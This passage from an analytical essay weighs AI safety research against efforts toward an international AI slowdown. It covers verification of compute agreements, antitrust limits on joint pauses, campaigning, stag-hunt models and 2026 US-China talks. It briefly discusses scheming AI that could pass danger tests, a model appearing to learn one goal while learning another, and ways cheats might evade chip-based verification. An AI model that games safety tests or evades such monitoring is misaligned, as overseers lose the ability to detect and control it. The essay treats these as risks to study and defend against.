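The ratings also describe what a Halt would achieve if countries managed to impose one. In the formula, they concern the chance of success under coordination, while the difficulty of imposing a Halt affects the probability of coordination. So even if Barnett and Scher are right that only a Halt is acceptably safe, it doesn't follow that all safety work should assume one.

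### Whether research needs more capable models

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research depends on feedback from experiments with real systems. Before capable language models existed, safety researchers had none to test, and in her view they made little progress. A pause could put them in a similar position. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could also advance in a sudden jump when the pause ended, leaving researchers little time to learn from each step.

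One reply is that a freeze doesn't take away the models researchers already have. When Belrose wrote, the best public model was GPT-4. If governments stopped training in 2029, as in *AI 2040*, researchers could study AI that was about a year away from automating coding, which is far better material than the researchers whose slow progress Belrose described had. Some theoretical work needs hardly any computing power, so a freeze wouldn't interrupt it. But experiments can't directly show how a more capable AI will behave if nobody may build one, and *AI 2040* agrees that alignment research would make less progress under Plan S for this reason.

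The risk of a sudden jump depends on what governments restrict. If they ban large training runs but let companies keep making better chips, developers can use those chips for much larger runs as soon as the ban ends. Limiting chip production reduces this risk. The critic who would destroy chip factories expects slow progress after a collapse because developers would first have to rebuild the factories.

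Plan A partly answers Belrose's objection, because developers keep improving AI until it can do expert-level research and only then pause. Greenblatt and Larsen's rough rule for how much AI speeds up safety research suggests how much pausing later might help. If governments froze AI for ten years at the level where it triples the labour in AI research, researchers would do about 19 years' worth of safety work. If AI stayed at that level for five years and then multiplied labour by 15 for the next five, they would do about 35 years' worth.

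Suppose each doubling of safety work adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success. The later pause would then raise a 50% chance of success to about 61%, if making AI more capable caused no catastrophe in the meantime. If the risk of such a catastrophe were above about 17%, the early freeze would be better. The bottleneck in human understanding that Greenblatt and Larsen expect around the handoff would reduce the benefit of waiting, so a lower risk would be enough to favor the early freeze.

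Governments don't have to decide in advance at what capability level to pause. *AI 2040* proposes pausing below expert level if developers can't show that their controls work. One reader of the scenario objects that it is already too late to rely on control, and that developers would need to return to AI that predates reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. A conditional pause works only if the tests reveal the danger in time, so research into whether a scheming AI could pass them is especially useful in a coordinated slowdown.

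Barnett and Scher distinguish an Off Switch, the means to stop AI development, from a Halt, which is actually stopping it. Someone who agrees with Belrose about an immediate pause could still support building an Off Switch for later use. Without one, a government that receives convincing evidence of scheming may have no way to act on it.

### Whether others would do the work anyway

Technical work seems to matter most under an agreement, because researchers have time to finish, every developer can use the result, and someone like Analyst 2 thinks the outcome is close enough that the work could change it. But if governments spend a decade and enormous sums on safety, other people may do the same work later with better tools. Someone who starts today could then contribute very little, even if safety research as a whole decides the outcome.

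This objection is strong on Lifland's figures. If researchers spread a million researcher-years evenly over a decade, they would do 100,000 each year, so one ordinary researcher-year completed now would bring the final result forward by about five minutes. This leaves out the work that AI does, which Alexander puts at tens of billions of researcher-years.

The doubling rule gives a similar result. One more researcher-year adds about 0.0036 to the log-odds when the total is 200, as in Plan D, but only about 0.0000007 when the total is a million. Analyst 2 thinks a given improvement in the log-odds does 25 times as much good under coordination, but she would still expect the extra researcher-year to do about 200 times as much good in a race. She also thinks a race is nearly six times as likely, so she would now do ordinary research for a race, reversing her earlier conclusion.

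This assumes that a year of work today is interchangeable with a year of work in 2035, which is often wrong. We can instead consider the probability that others would complete a particular project in time anyway. For Analyst 2's original project, with d = 0.1 in both worlds, most of the value still comes from the coordinated world unless that probability is above about 78%. This calculation includes the chance that others would do the work without her only under an agreement. If racing companies would also have done it, the threshold is higher.

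Regulators may need some results as soon as the agreement begins. In Plan A, they have about a year between the ban on new training and the start of development under new rules. In that time they will have to decide what counts as an acceptable safety case and which tests a developer must pass. Researchers hired in 2033 can improve those rules but will be too late to help write the ones needed in 2030. Tools for verifying the agreement are even more urgent, because countries may refuse to sign without them.

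Other projects take a long time however many people join them. Suppose a theory requires 12 steps, each taking a year and depending on the one before. If researchers start at the beginning of 2027, they finish at the end of 2038, before Plan A's limits on AI begin to loosen. If they start at the beginning of 2030, they finish at the end of 2041. A larger budget in the 2030s might let them try more approaches at each step or use AI to shorten the steps, but hiring more people wouldn't recover the three lost years.

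Training people also takes time. If the field had 1,000 researchers and doubled every year, it would take nearly seven years to reach 100,000. When a shortage of experienced supervisors limits growth, training good researchers before the agreement can have a lasting effect on the field's size and quality. The effect is much smaller if money is the main limit, or if AI can do most of the supervision.

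Early work can also help if the agreement fails. If the yearly risk is constant, the paper's estimate implies about a 28% chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within five years. A cheap safety method available in 2030 could still help if the race resumed in 2033, whereas a better one planned for 2038 might never arrive. This favours research that produces useful results early, even for someone who expects most of its value to come from a long slowdown.

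A larger field may neglect some problems because they are hard to measure or don't fit funders' priorities. One example is how to make AI competent at philosophy. One *AI 2040* author wishes the team had thought about this more carefully, but hopes the many people who will have years to work with human-level AI will make progress on it. Someone who starts on the problem now is partly betting that those people won't make progress, or that they will need an early account of what philosophical competence would look like before they can train an AI to have it.

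## Actions that change which world comes about

Some actions make an agreement more or less likely. A researcher who asks what would help most in a race, or most under an agreement, misses this effect because each question assumes which world comes about. The effect is the formula's third term, the change in the probability of coordination times the difference in success between the two worlds.

As a rough model, coordination requires that governments want a deal and can check that the other side is keeping it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they will want one in time and, if they do, a 50% chance that they can check it. The probability of coordination is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the figure both analysts use. Engineers who raised the chance of being able to check a deal to 60% would add three percentage points. That is worth 0.018 to Analyst 1, nearly as much as his research project, and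 about 0.015 to Analyst 2, three times as much as hers. Campaigners who raised the chance that governments want a deal to 40% would add five points. If both groups succeeded, they would add nine points instead of eight, because inspection tools bring an agreement closer only if governments want one.

### Making a deal checkable

When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes him while arguing for verification, or checking that every party follows the agreed rules.

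*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares happened as described and complied with the rules, and they have to rule out undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. Six sources of evidence could help: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These sources are largely independent, so a country that cheated would have to evade all of them.

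A tap copies the data that chips send one another. In one design, the developer declares which program produced the data, and inspectors rerun random parts of that program on a small cluster that both sides trust. If they rerun 1% of the parts, a developer who has falsified one part will probably avoid detection, but one who has falsified 300 has only a 5% chance of doing so. A secret training run lasting months would involve far more than 300 falsified parts. The harder problems are ensuring the recording is complete and telling cheating from the small differences that can appear when chips run the same program twice. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot of such a system that it is building on one rack of Nvidia chips.

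Some tools are much closer to use than others. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation, but expect cheats to be able to get round the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points to confidential computing, in which a chip runs agreed code on private data and reveals only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such a check. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't trust it to withstand attacks by the United States or China, and he expects a more robust system to take a few years.

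Governments could still reach a deal before then. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But a government has to want an agreement badly to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. Better verification tools reduce the political will a deal requires, so they can matter even if a deal is possible without them.

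*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes an agreement's technical mechanisms from its rules and from the institution that settles disputes and punishes violations. The technical mechanisms can't supply the other two. For example, a perfect chip-tracking system wouldn't help two governments that disagreed about what to ban.

Verification research also has risks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that it could serve as a guide for evaders. Friendly attackers can reduce this risk by finding the weaknesses first. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. Another risk is that whoever controls the monitoring gains too much power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, such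 as switching off chips.

The field's small size makes it attractive to someone choosing a project. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* claims that one person with the right skills can make a difference. It is a recruitment appeal, so it may exaggerate, but the claim is plausible because the pilots are at an early stage.

### Evidence that changes what governments will pay

Shocks can make rivals cooperate quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the 9/11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or clear experimental evidence could have a similar effect. Of these, researchers can work only on the experimental evidence in advance.

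Gan's payoffs, discussed earlier, help show how much evidence of danger it would take to change a company's decision. A company that used the six-month training method alone would lose about 15% of its expected payoff and could remove only its own third of the danger. Even if the method worked perfectly, the company would use it only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 39%. If an enforced rule delayed all three companies equally, each company would gain from the same perfect method if it thought the chance was above about 2%. Evidence that raised a company's estimate from 1% to 10% wouldn't make it slow down alone, but could make it support a common rule. Many of Gan's numbers are assumptions, so the gap between the thresholds is more informative than either figure.

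Evidence that an AI system is dangerous doesn't always encourage restraint. A test showing that the system can break into foreign computer networks also shows governments what they could do with it. Evidence that developers can't control the system is more likely to encourage restraint, because a weapon that may harm its owner is less attractive.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warned in August 2026 that public pressure could push governments into hasty measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. It recommends agreeing in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky and what should happen if a company conducts such research. The company would then move computing power and staff to safety research, to protecting society or to serving customers. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could accept such a rule, since those who expect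 slow progress also expect that it will never apply.

The rule needs measurements. IFP wants companies to publish how much AI research they delegate to AI, how often people review it, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. IFP isn't sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harms, but Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says IFP's preferred approach will be impossible to implement without preparation now.

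### Legal room for companies to cooperate

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American competition law could make this difficult. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. A court might treat a pause the same way, because it is an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

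Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on it and notify other developers, who would then pause work on similar models. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, but also little reason to expect the pause to hold. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most legal risk. A shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses would be easier to defend. The commitments, notices and penalties that would make the pause work are also the evidence a prosecutor would need.

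Arguing that a pause is for safety may not protect companies from antitrust liability. The US Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's claim that price competition would endanger the public. A court might be more lenient because AI risk is catastrophic, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

Companies have less drastic ways to cooperate, such as testing one another's models, reporting incidents and sharing alignment methods. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. Regulators could issue guidelines on which kinds of cooperation they would tolerate. A law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would solve the problem more completely, because developers who stopped would be obeying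 the law rather than conspiring, but Felstead doesn't expect one soon. He also wants any exemption to be narrow so that companies can't use it to hide ordinary collusion.

Legal reform helps only if companies already want to cooperate, and it doesn't make foreign rivals join them. It may be most useful as a step towards an international deal, since companies that have tested one another's models and paused together would know which rules work.

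### Giving politicians a reason to act

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, thinks politicians hear good arguments but have no voters who reward them for acting. It reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its case but said she couldn't act without public support. It is therefore trying to build an organised group of voters who care about the risk.

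A separate organisation, PauseAI US, brought volunteers to Washington in 2026 for training, a protest and meetings with congressional staff. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, they asked for a treaty to halt frontier AI and for public statements about extinction risk, and suggested a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risk as a more moderate option. In Britain, PauseAI UK helped organise a parliamentary debate in December 2025, sent all MPs a memo and drafted some of the speeches.

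These are records of activity, and it is much harder to show that the campaigning changed the probability of a treaty. The Washington account describes the campaign as impressive, but says it was hard to tell how well the meetings had gone and that the protest didn't seem to attract much outside attention. Campaigning can also backfire if it makes AI researchers or officials hostile to the people raising the alarm. The case for campaigning rests on the size of its possible effect. If a campaign had one chance in a hundred of raising the probability of coordination by ten percentage points, it would be worth 0.0006 to Analyst 1 and 0.0005 to Analyst 2, which may be a lot for a few volunteers to achieve.

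### Buying time or solving alignment

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that many alignment researchers should try to delay AGI. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were already doing this and recommended raising the share to 40 to 60%. Their examples of such work included talking to AI companies, developing tests that could lead a company to hold back a model, and turning theoretical worries into experiments. One experiment they cited showed that an AI system can appear to learn one goal while learning another.

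Larsen and colleagues had several reasons for favoring delay. A one-year delay gives everyone in the field another year, which is most valuable just before AGI, when there are more researchers and they know more about the systems they have to align. AI assistants might also make a year of research at that stage worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. Research talent is also very uneven. If the best researchers are 50 to 100 times as valuable as a typical one, a typical researcher may do more good by giving them more time. But Larsen and colleagues wanted people with promising ideas to continue their research.

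The next day a commenter, Linch, raised the rough objection that trying to slow AI down looked 100 times less efficient than trying to align it, because there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people working on AI capabilities.

If there are 300 alignment researchers, one person's year of research adds about 1/300 of the field's annual output. To do as much good by buying time, that person would have to delay AGI by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours. If all 30,000 capabilities workers contribute equally, this means removing 100 person-years of their work. Based on the estimate by Larsen and colleagues, a delay of three to six hours would be enough close to AGI, which means removing 10 to 20 person-years.

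So Linch's objection works well against persuading capabilities researchers one at a time, but much less well against a test that makes every leading company hold back a model for a week. Few people get the chance to develop such a test, and anyone who switches careers to buy time needs a plausible way to affect whole companies or governments.

The timing of a delay also matters, because a careful company that slows down early may use up the lead it will need later. Larsen and colleagues thought the leading developers were more than six months ahead of less careful rivals, but Larsen considered the risk that those rivals would catch up the strongest argument against buying time.

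By 2026 the proposal had shifted toward government action. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, and Larsen helped write the plan for an international slowdown in *AI 2040*. Much of the work needed to pace or slow AI development is technical, so researchers who want to buy time no longer have to leave research.

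People still disagree about how much a campaign for a halt should support alignment research. PauseAI US told its volunteers, "We cautiously support some technical safety work", but it doesn't work with AI companies because it thinks their safety staff are too vulnerable to industry influence. A critic commenting on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* called this position "insane" and argued that only an international agreement could prevent AGI. The critic thought solving alignment was essential because, if worried people merely stay out of research, those who see no danger will continue, helped by cheaper chips. The author, who supports many kinds of alignment research, replied that some work presented as safety research mainly improves capabilities or leaves researchers dependent on the companies. The author also thought short timelines could explain the caution, because alignment was unlikely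 to catch up in time even with far more resources.

The critic is right that a researcher who quits does almost nothing to bring a treaty closer. Whether a campaign should spend its next pound on research or lobbying is a separate question, and the answer depends on what each would add. The campaign also needs the research. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI told a technical safety researcher that its meetings with politicians couldn't work without technical safety research to point to.

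### When an action backfires

Safety progress can weaken the case for restraint. If a method really makes a race safer, governments need an agreement somewhat less, so losing one does less harm. The greater danger is that they overestimate the method. This happened in the earlier example, where a reassuring research result removed most of the benefit Analyst 1 hoped for and turned the benefit Analyst 2 hoped for into a net harm.

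Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing what their method fails to do. A safety method can also make an agreement easier to reach. Larsen and colleagues thought companies would slow down only if their leaders were worried and had something feasible to do. Without a safety method, negotiators can only ask developers to stop, which may be a greater burden than using a method would be. The case for an agreement is particularly strong when a method has a high safety tax, because racing companies won't use it voluntarily.

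Rules can also end up restricting only the careful developers. Public concern might lead to limits on companies that say they are building AGI, but not on a company that dismisses the risk and claims to be building powerful tools. The usual reply is to base the limits on computing power or on what a system can do, whatever its developer calls it. Larsen and colleagues add that talented people may refuse to work for a company that avoids audits if audits become normal.

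This doesn't solve the problem of foreign rivals. IFP says policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, and it recommends stronger US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve the American lead. These controls may give the United States more time and bargaining power, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate. Baker and colleagues suggest that verification might eventually let the United States check how foreign buyers use its chips instead of banning sales to whole countries.

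A third danger is Belrose's sudden jump at the end of a pause, when developers can use all the accumulated computing power. If available computing power triples every year and a treaty that freezes the size of the largest training run collapses after three years, developers can make a run 27 times as large as the last one. Besides limiting chip production, governments could let the permitted size grow gradually. If it doubled every year, a collapse after three years would allow a jump of only about 3.4 times.

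IFP proposes moving computing power from training to customers and safety research. That would be a good use of the chips, but the danger would remain because the owners could switch them back to training. Inspectors who could detect the switch would at least give other governments some warning.

### Technical work that counts in both worlds

Verification tools are also useful without a treaty. Harack expects them to let customers confirm which model they are using and let auditors examine training data and model weights without exposing a company's secrets. So companies might pay to develop some of the technology even in a race, although a version for sensitive military sites would need much stronger security.

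Measuring danger can be useful at every stage. With a reliable test for scheming, a racing company would know when to hold back a model. Before an agreement, governments could see from the test results why they need one, and afterwards regulators could use the test to decide which models developers may train or release.

Suppose developing such a test adds half as much to the log-odds of success as the analysts' original research does, but also raises the probability of coordination by one percentage point.

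| Project | Value to Analyst 1 | Value to Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original research, d = 0.1 | 0.0192 | 0.0046 |
| Campaign that adds one point of coordination | 0.0060 | 0.0049 |
| Danger test, d = 0.05 plus one point of coordination | 0.0156 | 0.0072 |

The test is Analyst 2's best choice, and it gives Analyst 1 about 80% of the value of his own best choice. Analyst 1 would also prefer the test if it raised the probability of coordination by more than 1.6 percentage points. The two analysts could fund it together without first agreeing on the chance of success in a race.

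All of this depends on the test being reliable. If a scheming AI could pass it, the project could do harm, because a racing company might release the model and governments might lose interest in a deal.

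## How likely coordination is, and what else would then be true

Both analysts put the probability of coordination at 0.15, but so far they have no evidence for that estimate. No government has had to decide whether to stop short of superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. But people have held back other dangerous technologies, and in 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to discuss the risks of this one.

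### Technologies that people held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about AI had dismissed restraint too early. They were willing to try designing a godlike AI that would stay good, but treated persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopeless. Grace wasn't sure whether anyone should slow AI down, but she thought the first guess should be "probably", and that the idea deserved the same ambition as alignment research.

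Her main evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people slowed or avoided because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries might gain an advantage by editing their citizens' genes, but hardly any try, and this restraint came about without a treaty. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

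Governments have also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radiological "death dust", even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

Lists of technologies that people held back probably leave out many cases, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few records and people later assume it would never have worked. On the other hand, many of the known projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, not caution. Such a list also can't give a success rate without a matching list of technologies that people didn't hold back.

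AI looks harder to hold back than most of these examples. Restraint came more easily when a technology needed many years of work before it earned anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next, and several of them are competing. The precedents are a good reason to reject a near-zero probability of coordination, but we can't use them to tell whether it is 5% or 30%.

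Most of Grace's examples also aren't coordination in the sense used here, because countries made similar choices separately and nobody enforced an agreement between them. If every government believed that superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens, separate national bans might be enough. Governments that were less sure would still need a way to check on one another.

### Whether a partial success would be enough

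The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to what a coordinated world would need. In the 1960s many people expected nuclear weapons to spread widely within a few decades. Only about four states have acquired them since the treaty, while many more have built nuclear power stations.

Critics of the comparison say that AI needs a much higher standard, because a single misaligned superintelligence might destroy the world. Five states already had nuclear weapons when the treaty began, and the rival powers went on to build thousands more. Humanity has survived this so far because owning a nuclear weapon doesn't destroy the world. If the first nuclear explosion had been certain to ignite the atmosphere, a treaty with the same record would have been useless.

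Defenders reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty aimed to stop more states from getting the bomb. Five states already had it when the treaty began, but the same approach could have kept the number at zero if it had started before any state had one. Governments can still start from zero with superintelligence. It is unclear, though, whether they would have agreed to ban nuclear weapons before Hiroshima. Some critics think the Cold War rivals would have built the bomb even if scientists had strong evidence that it would ignite the atmosphere.

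Suppose ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping to an agreement. The chance that all ten keep to it is 35%. But if inspectors stop nine out of ten cheats before they finish, the chance that nobody secretly builds superintelligence is about 90%. So an AI agreement can survive some violations, as long as cheating takes enough chips and time for inspectors to catch most of it.

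In his 80,000 Hours interview, as reported by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares an AI deal with the nuclear treaty. In both cases the leading power restrains itself to get a deal. But he thinks a country's AI systems would more likely than not turn on it under current conditions, while its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to. He also thinks a president could do far more to become a dictator at home with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons. Both differences give a government's own citizens a reason to want limits on its AI.

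He thinks the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better guide to what a deal would look like. The two countries had been nearly enemies, and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project throughout. American and Soviet officials still worked together constantly because both governments wanted to win the same war.

### When racing is the wrong move

People who think coordination is hopeless often assume that each side does better by racing, no matter what the other side does. Grace tests this assumption with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and a player who builds loses one unit. A player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units. The table shows a player's expected result.

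| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice here is to do whatever its rival does. They can both hold back without a treaty if they trust each other, but will both build if they don't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

Which game the players are in depends on the chance of disaster. With Grace's payoffs, building is always better if the chance is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. Grace made up these payoffs, and she points out that human extinction is worse than losing ten times the cost of building an AI. If the loss from a disaster is 100 units instead of ten, matching the rival becomes the best choice once the chance of disaster is above about 8%. According to Grace, the median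 machine-learning researcher surveyed at the time put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%, close to that threshold.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes a similar argument with different numbers in a March 2026 essay. In his version, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence alone, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the survivors live in a world somewhere between the one you would choose and the one your rival would choose.

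Suppose your preferred world is worth 1, the shared world 0.75, the rival's world 0.5 and extinction 0. If the rival rushes, rushing gives you 0.5 and holding back gives 0.2. If the rival holds back, rushing still gives you 0.5, but holding back gives 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. You would rush against a cautious rival only if you thought the rival's world was worth less than about 11% of your own.

This makes an agreement easier to keep, because neither side has to give up something it would prefer to do. But the argument works only for governments that believe the risk is large. A leader who thinks loss of control is science fiction will race against a cautious rival and may not even want a mutual slowdown. Carlsmith also warns that predictions can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, since both sides will race if each is sure that the other will.

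### How long governments could hold back

Carlsmith considers a lack of political will the main obstacle, but warns against judging future will by today's politics. Attitudes may change as AI begins to transform people's lives, and governments have made enormous efforts before, as in the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. He thinks strong domestic regulation is fairly likely. He expects international restraint to be much harder, although dangerous AI currently requires large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, and governments can monitor those chips.

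Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips, and better algorithms gradually reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader paused and algorithms kept improving at that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. A pause should slow these improvements, because fewer people would work on them with fewer chips, but AI systems that do research could speed them up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about a pause lasting decades.

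An agreement that lets development resume has the further problem that reviewing safety cases could expose secrets. A domestic regulator can examine a company's safety case and keep its methods from competitors, but an international body would have Chinese and American staff, and each government would expect its secrets to reach the other. Plan A avoids this by making the research public, which requires the leading country to give up its lead in algorithms. Carlsmith expects that country's national security officials to find this very hard to accept. A complete halt avoids the problem because it needs no approvals, but he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan that offers no way to continue.

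Governments also need to think the delay is worthwhile, even though it prolongs risks that a safe superintelligence might remove. Carlsmith puts an average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75% and the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. On Lifland's estimates, Plan A cuts that risk by 47 points compared with an open race, an average of nearly five points a year over a ten-year delay.

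The last years of a long delay would achieve less than the first. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that they would benefit from a slowdown of at most a few years. Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight and would accept a longer slowdown, but elected governments may be closer to Bostrom's position. Both the politics and the technology therefore make an agreement of a few years more likely than one lasting decades.

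Some governments may also resist for reasons that people worried about AI should take seriously. Carlsmith's greatest concern is that international restraint could concentrate power, especially if one country used military dominance to enforce it. He also thinks democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states, for example by regulating their own companies while other countries keep developing AI. These objections are weaker against an agreement that keeps several countries at a similar level, but that kind of agreement would also require the leading country to give up the most.

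### Signs from 2026

There was more movement towards restraint in 2026 than Grace could point to in 2022. In the July letter, employees of AI companies asked for international work on pacing AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare on 3 August that OpenAI and Anthropic had called the request reasonable, which he found very encouraging because the companies had until recently planned to race. A company gives up much less by supporting a government's power to slow everyone than by slowing down alone, so the endorsement is better evidence about a common rule than about what either company would do without one.

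In September, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except in what they call the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The difference is small, but it is a good reason to compare both governments' accounts before deciding what they have agreed.

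Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gives no rules. It adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

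None of this limits how fast anyone may build AI or lets inspectors into a data centre. The military agreement covers how armies use AI, so both countries could honour it while racing at full speed. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The incident channel may matter more, because a warning can lead the two governments to coordinate only if both hear about it and believe it.

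Other events in the same week point towards a race. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Calling for coordination is easier for Xi than for Trump because China is behind. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough.

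Governments that talk regularly can negotiate faster if they later decide they want a deal, but the talks are much weaker evidence that they will want one, since the American president was still rejecting binding rules in November. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A commitment to let each other check even one thing, such as the number of chips in a single data centre, would be stronger evidence that they want a deal than another general promise.

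### What the stated probabilities refer to

The clearest published probabilities come from the team behind *AI 2040*, and they don't all describe the same event.

| Whose estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the scenario's authors, as Hamamoto reports | Plan A | 3 to 15% |
| The authors, as Rodriguez and Cox report | Plan A "or something like it" | 5 to 20% |
| Kokotajlo before the Hugging Face incident | Plan A | 15% |
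| Kokotajlo after the incident | Plan A | 18% |

Lawfare's host read out the last two figures in the August interview, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute them. The host also said that Kokotajlo had lowered the probability of Plan D, the open race, from 30% to 20%. Plan A gained only three of those ten percentage points, so the other seven must have gone to other outcomes, which could include a short domestic slowdown or a campaign of sabotage against China. An incident that makes an open race less likely doesn't necessarily make an international deal much more likely.

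None of these figures is exactly the P(coordination) in the formula. Coordination is more likely than Plan A alone, because an enforced agreement could also take the form of Plan S or something nobody has yet described. But the formula also assumes that the parties keep to the agreement, and some deals will collapse. The estimate Friedman reports implies that a deal would have a 52% chance of surviving ten years in good order. If governments had an 18% chance of reaching a deal, the probability of one that lasted a decade would be about 9%.

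The estimates also come from people who know one another, worked on the same scenario and are promoting the plan. This could make the estimates too hopeful, or too pessimistic, since these people have spent more time than most studying how a deal might fail. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right to say that their emphasis on a race with China reinforces a harmful story. If so, their widely read forecast of a race could slightly lower the chance of the deal they want.

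The analysts don't need a precise probability of coordination, because almost the whole range from 3 to 20% lies between the thresholds at which they would change their minds about which world matters most for research (4% for Analyst 2 and 70% for Analyst 1). The value of raising the probability by one percentage point is also the same wherever it starts. But the starting probability matters to someone whose project works only under an agreement, because that project is worth nearly seven times as much at 20% as at 3%.

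### If a warning comes first

A single probability of coordination doesn't describe the circumstances in which governments would agree. If they do sign a treaty, the world will probably differ from today's in other ways too, because something will have changed their minds. Whatever changed their minds may also have changed which safety work is useful.

Suppose there is a 40% chance of a clear warning, meaning an event that convinces most governments, while they still have time to act, that they could lose control of AI. Suppose also that governments have a 30% chance of coordinating if they get a warning and a 5% chance if they don't. These numbers are invented for illustration.

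| | Coordination | Race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| No clear warning | 3% | 57% | 60% |
| Total | 15% | 85% | 100% |

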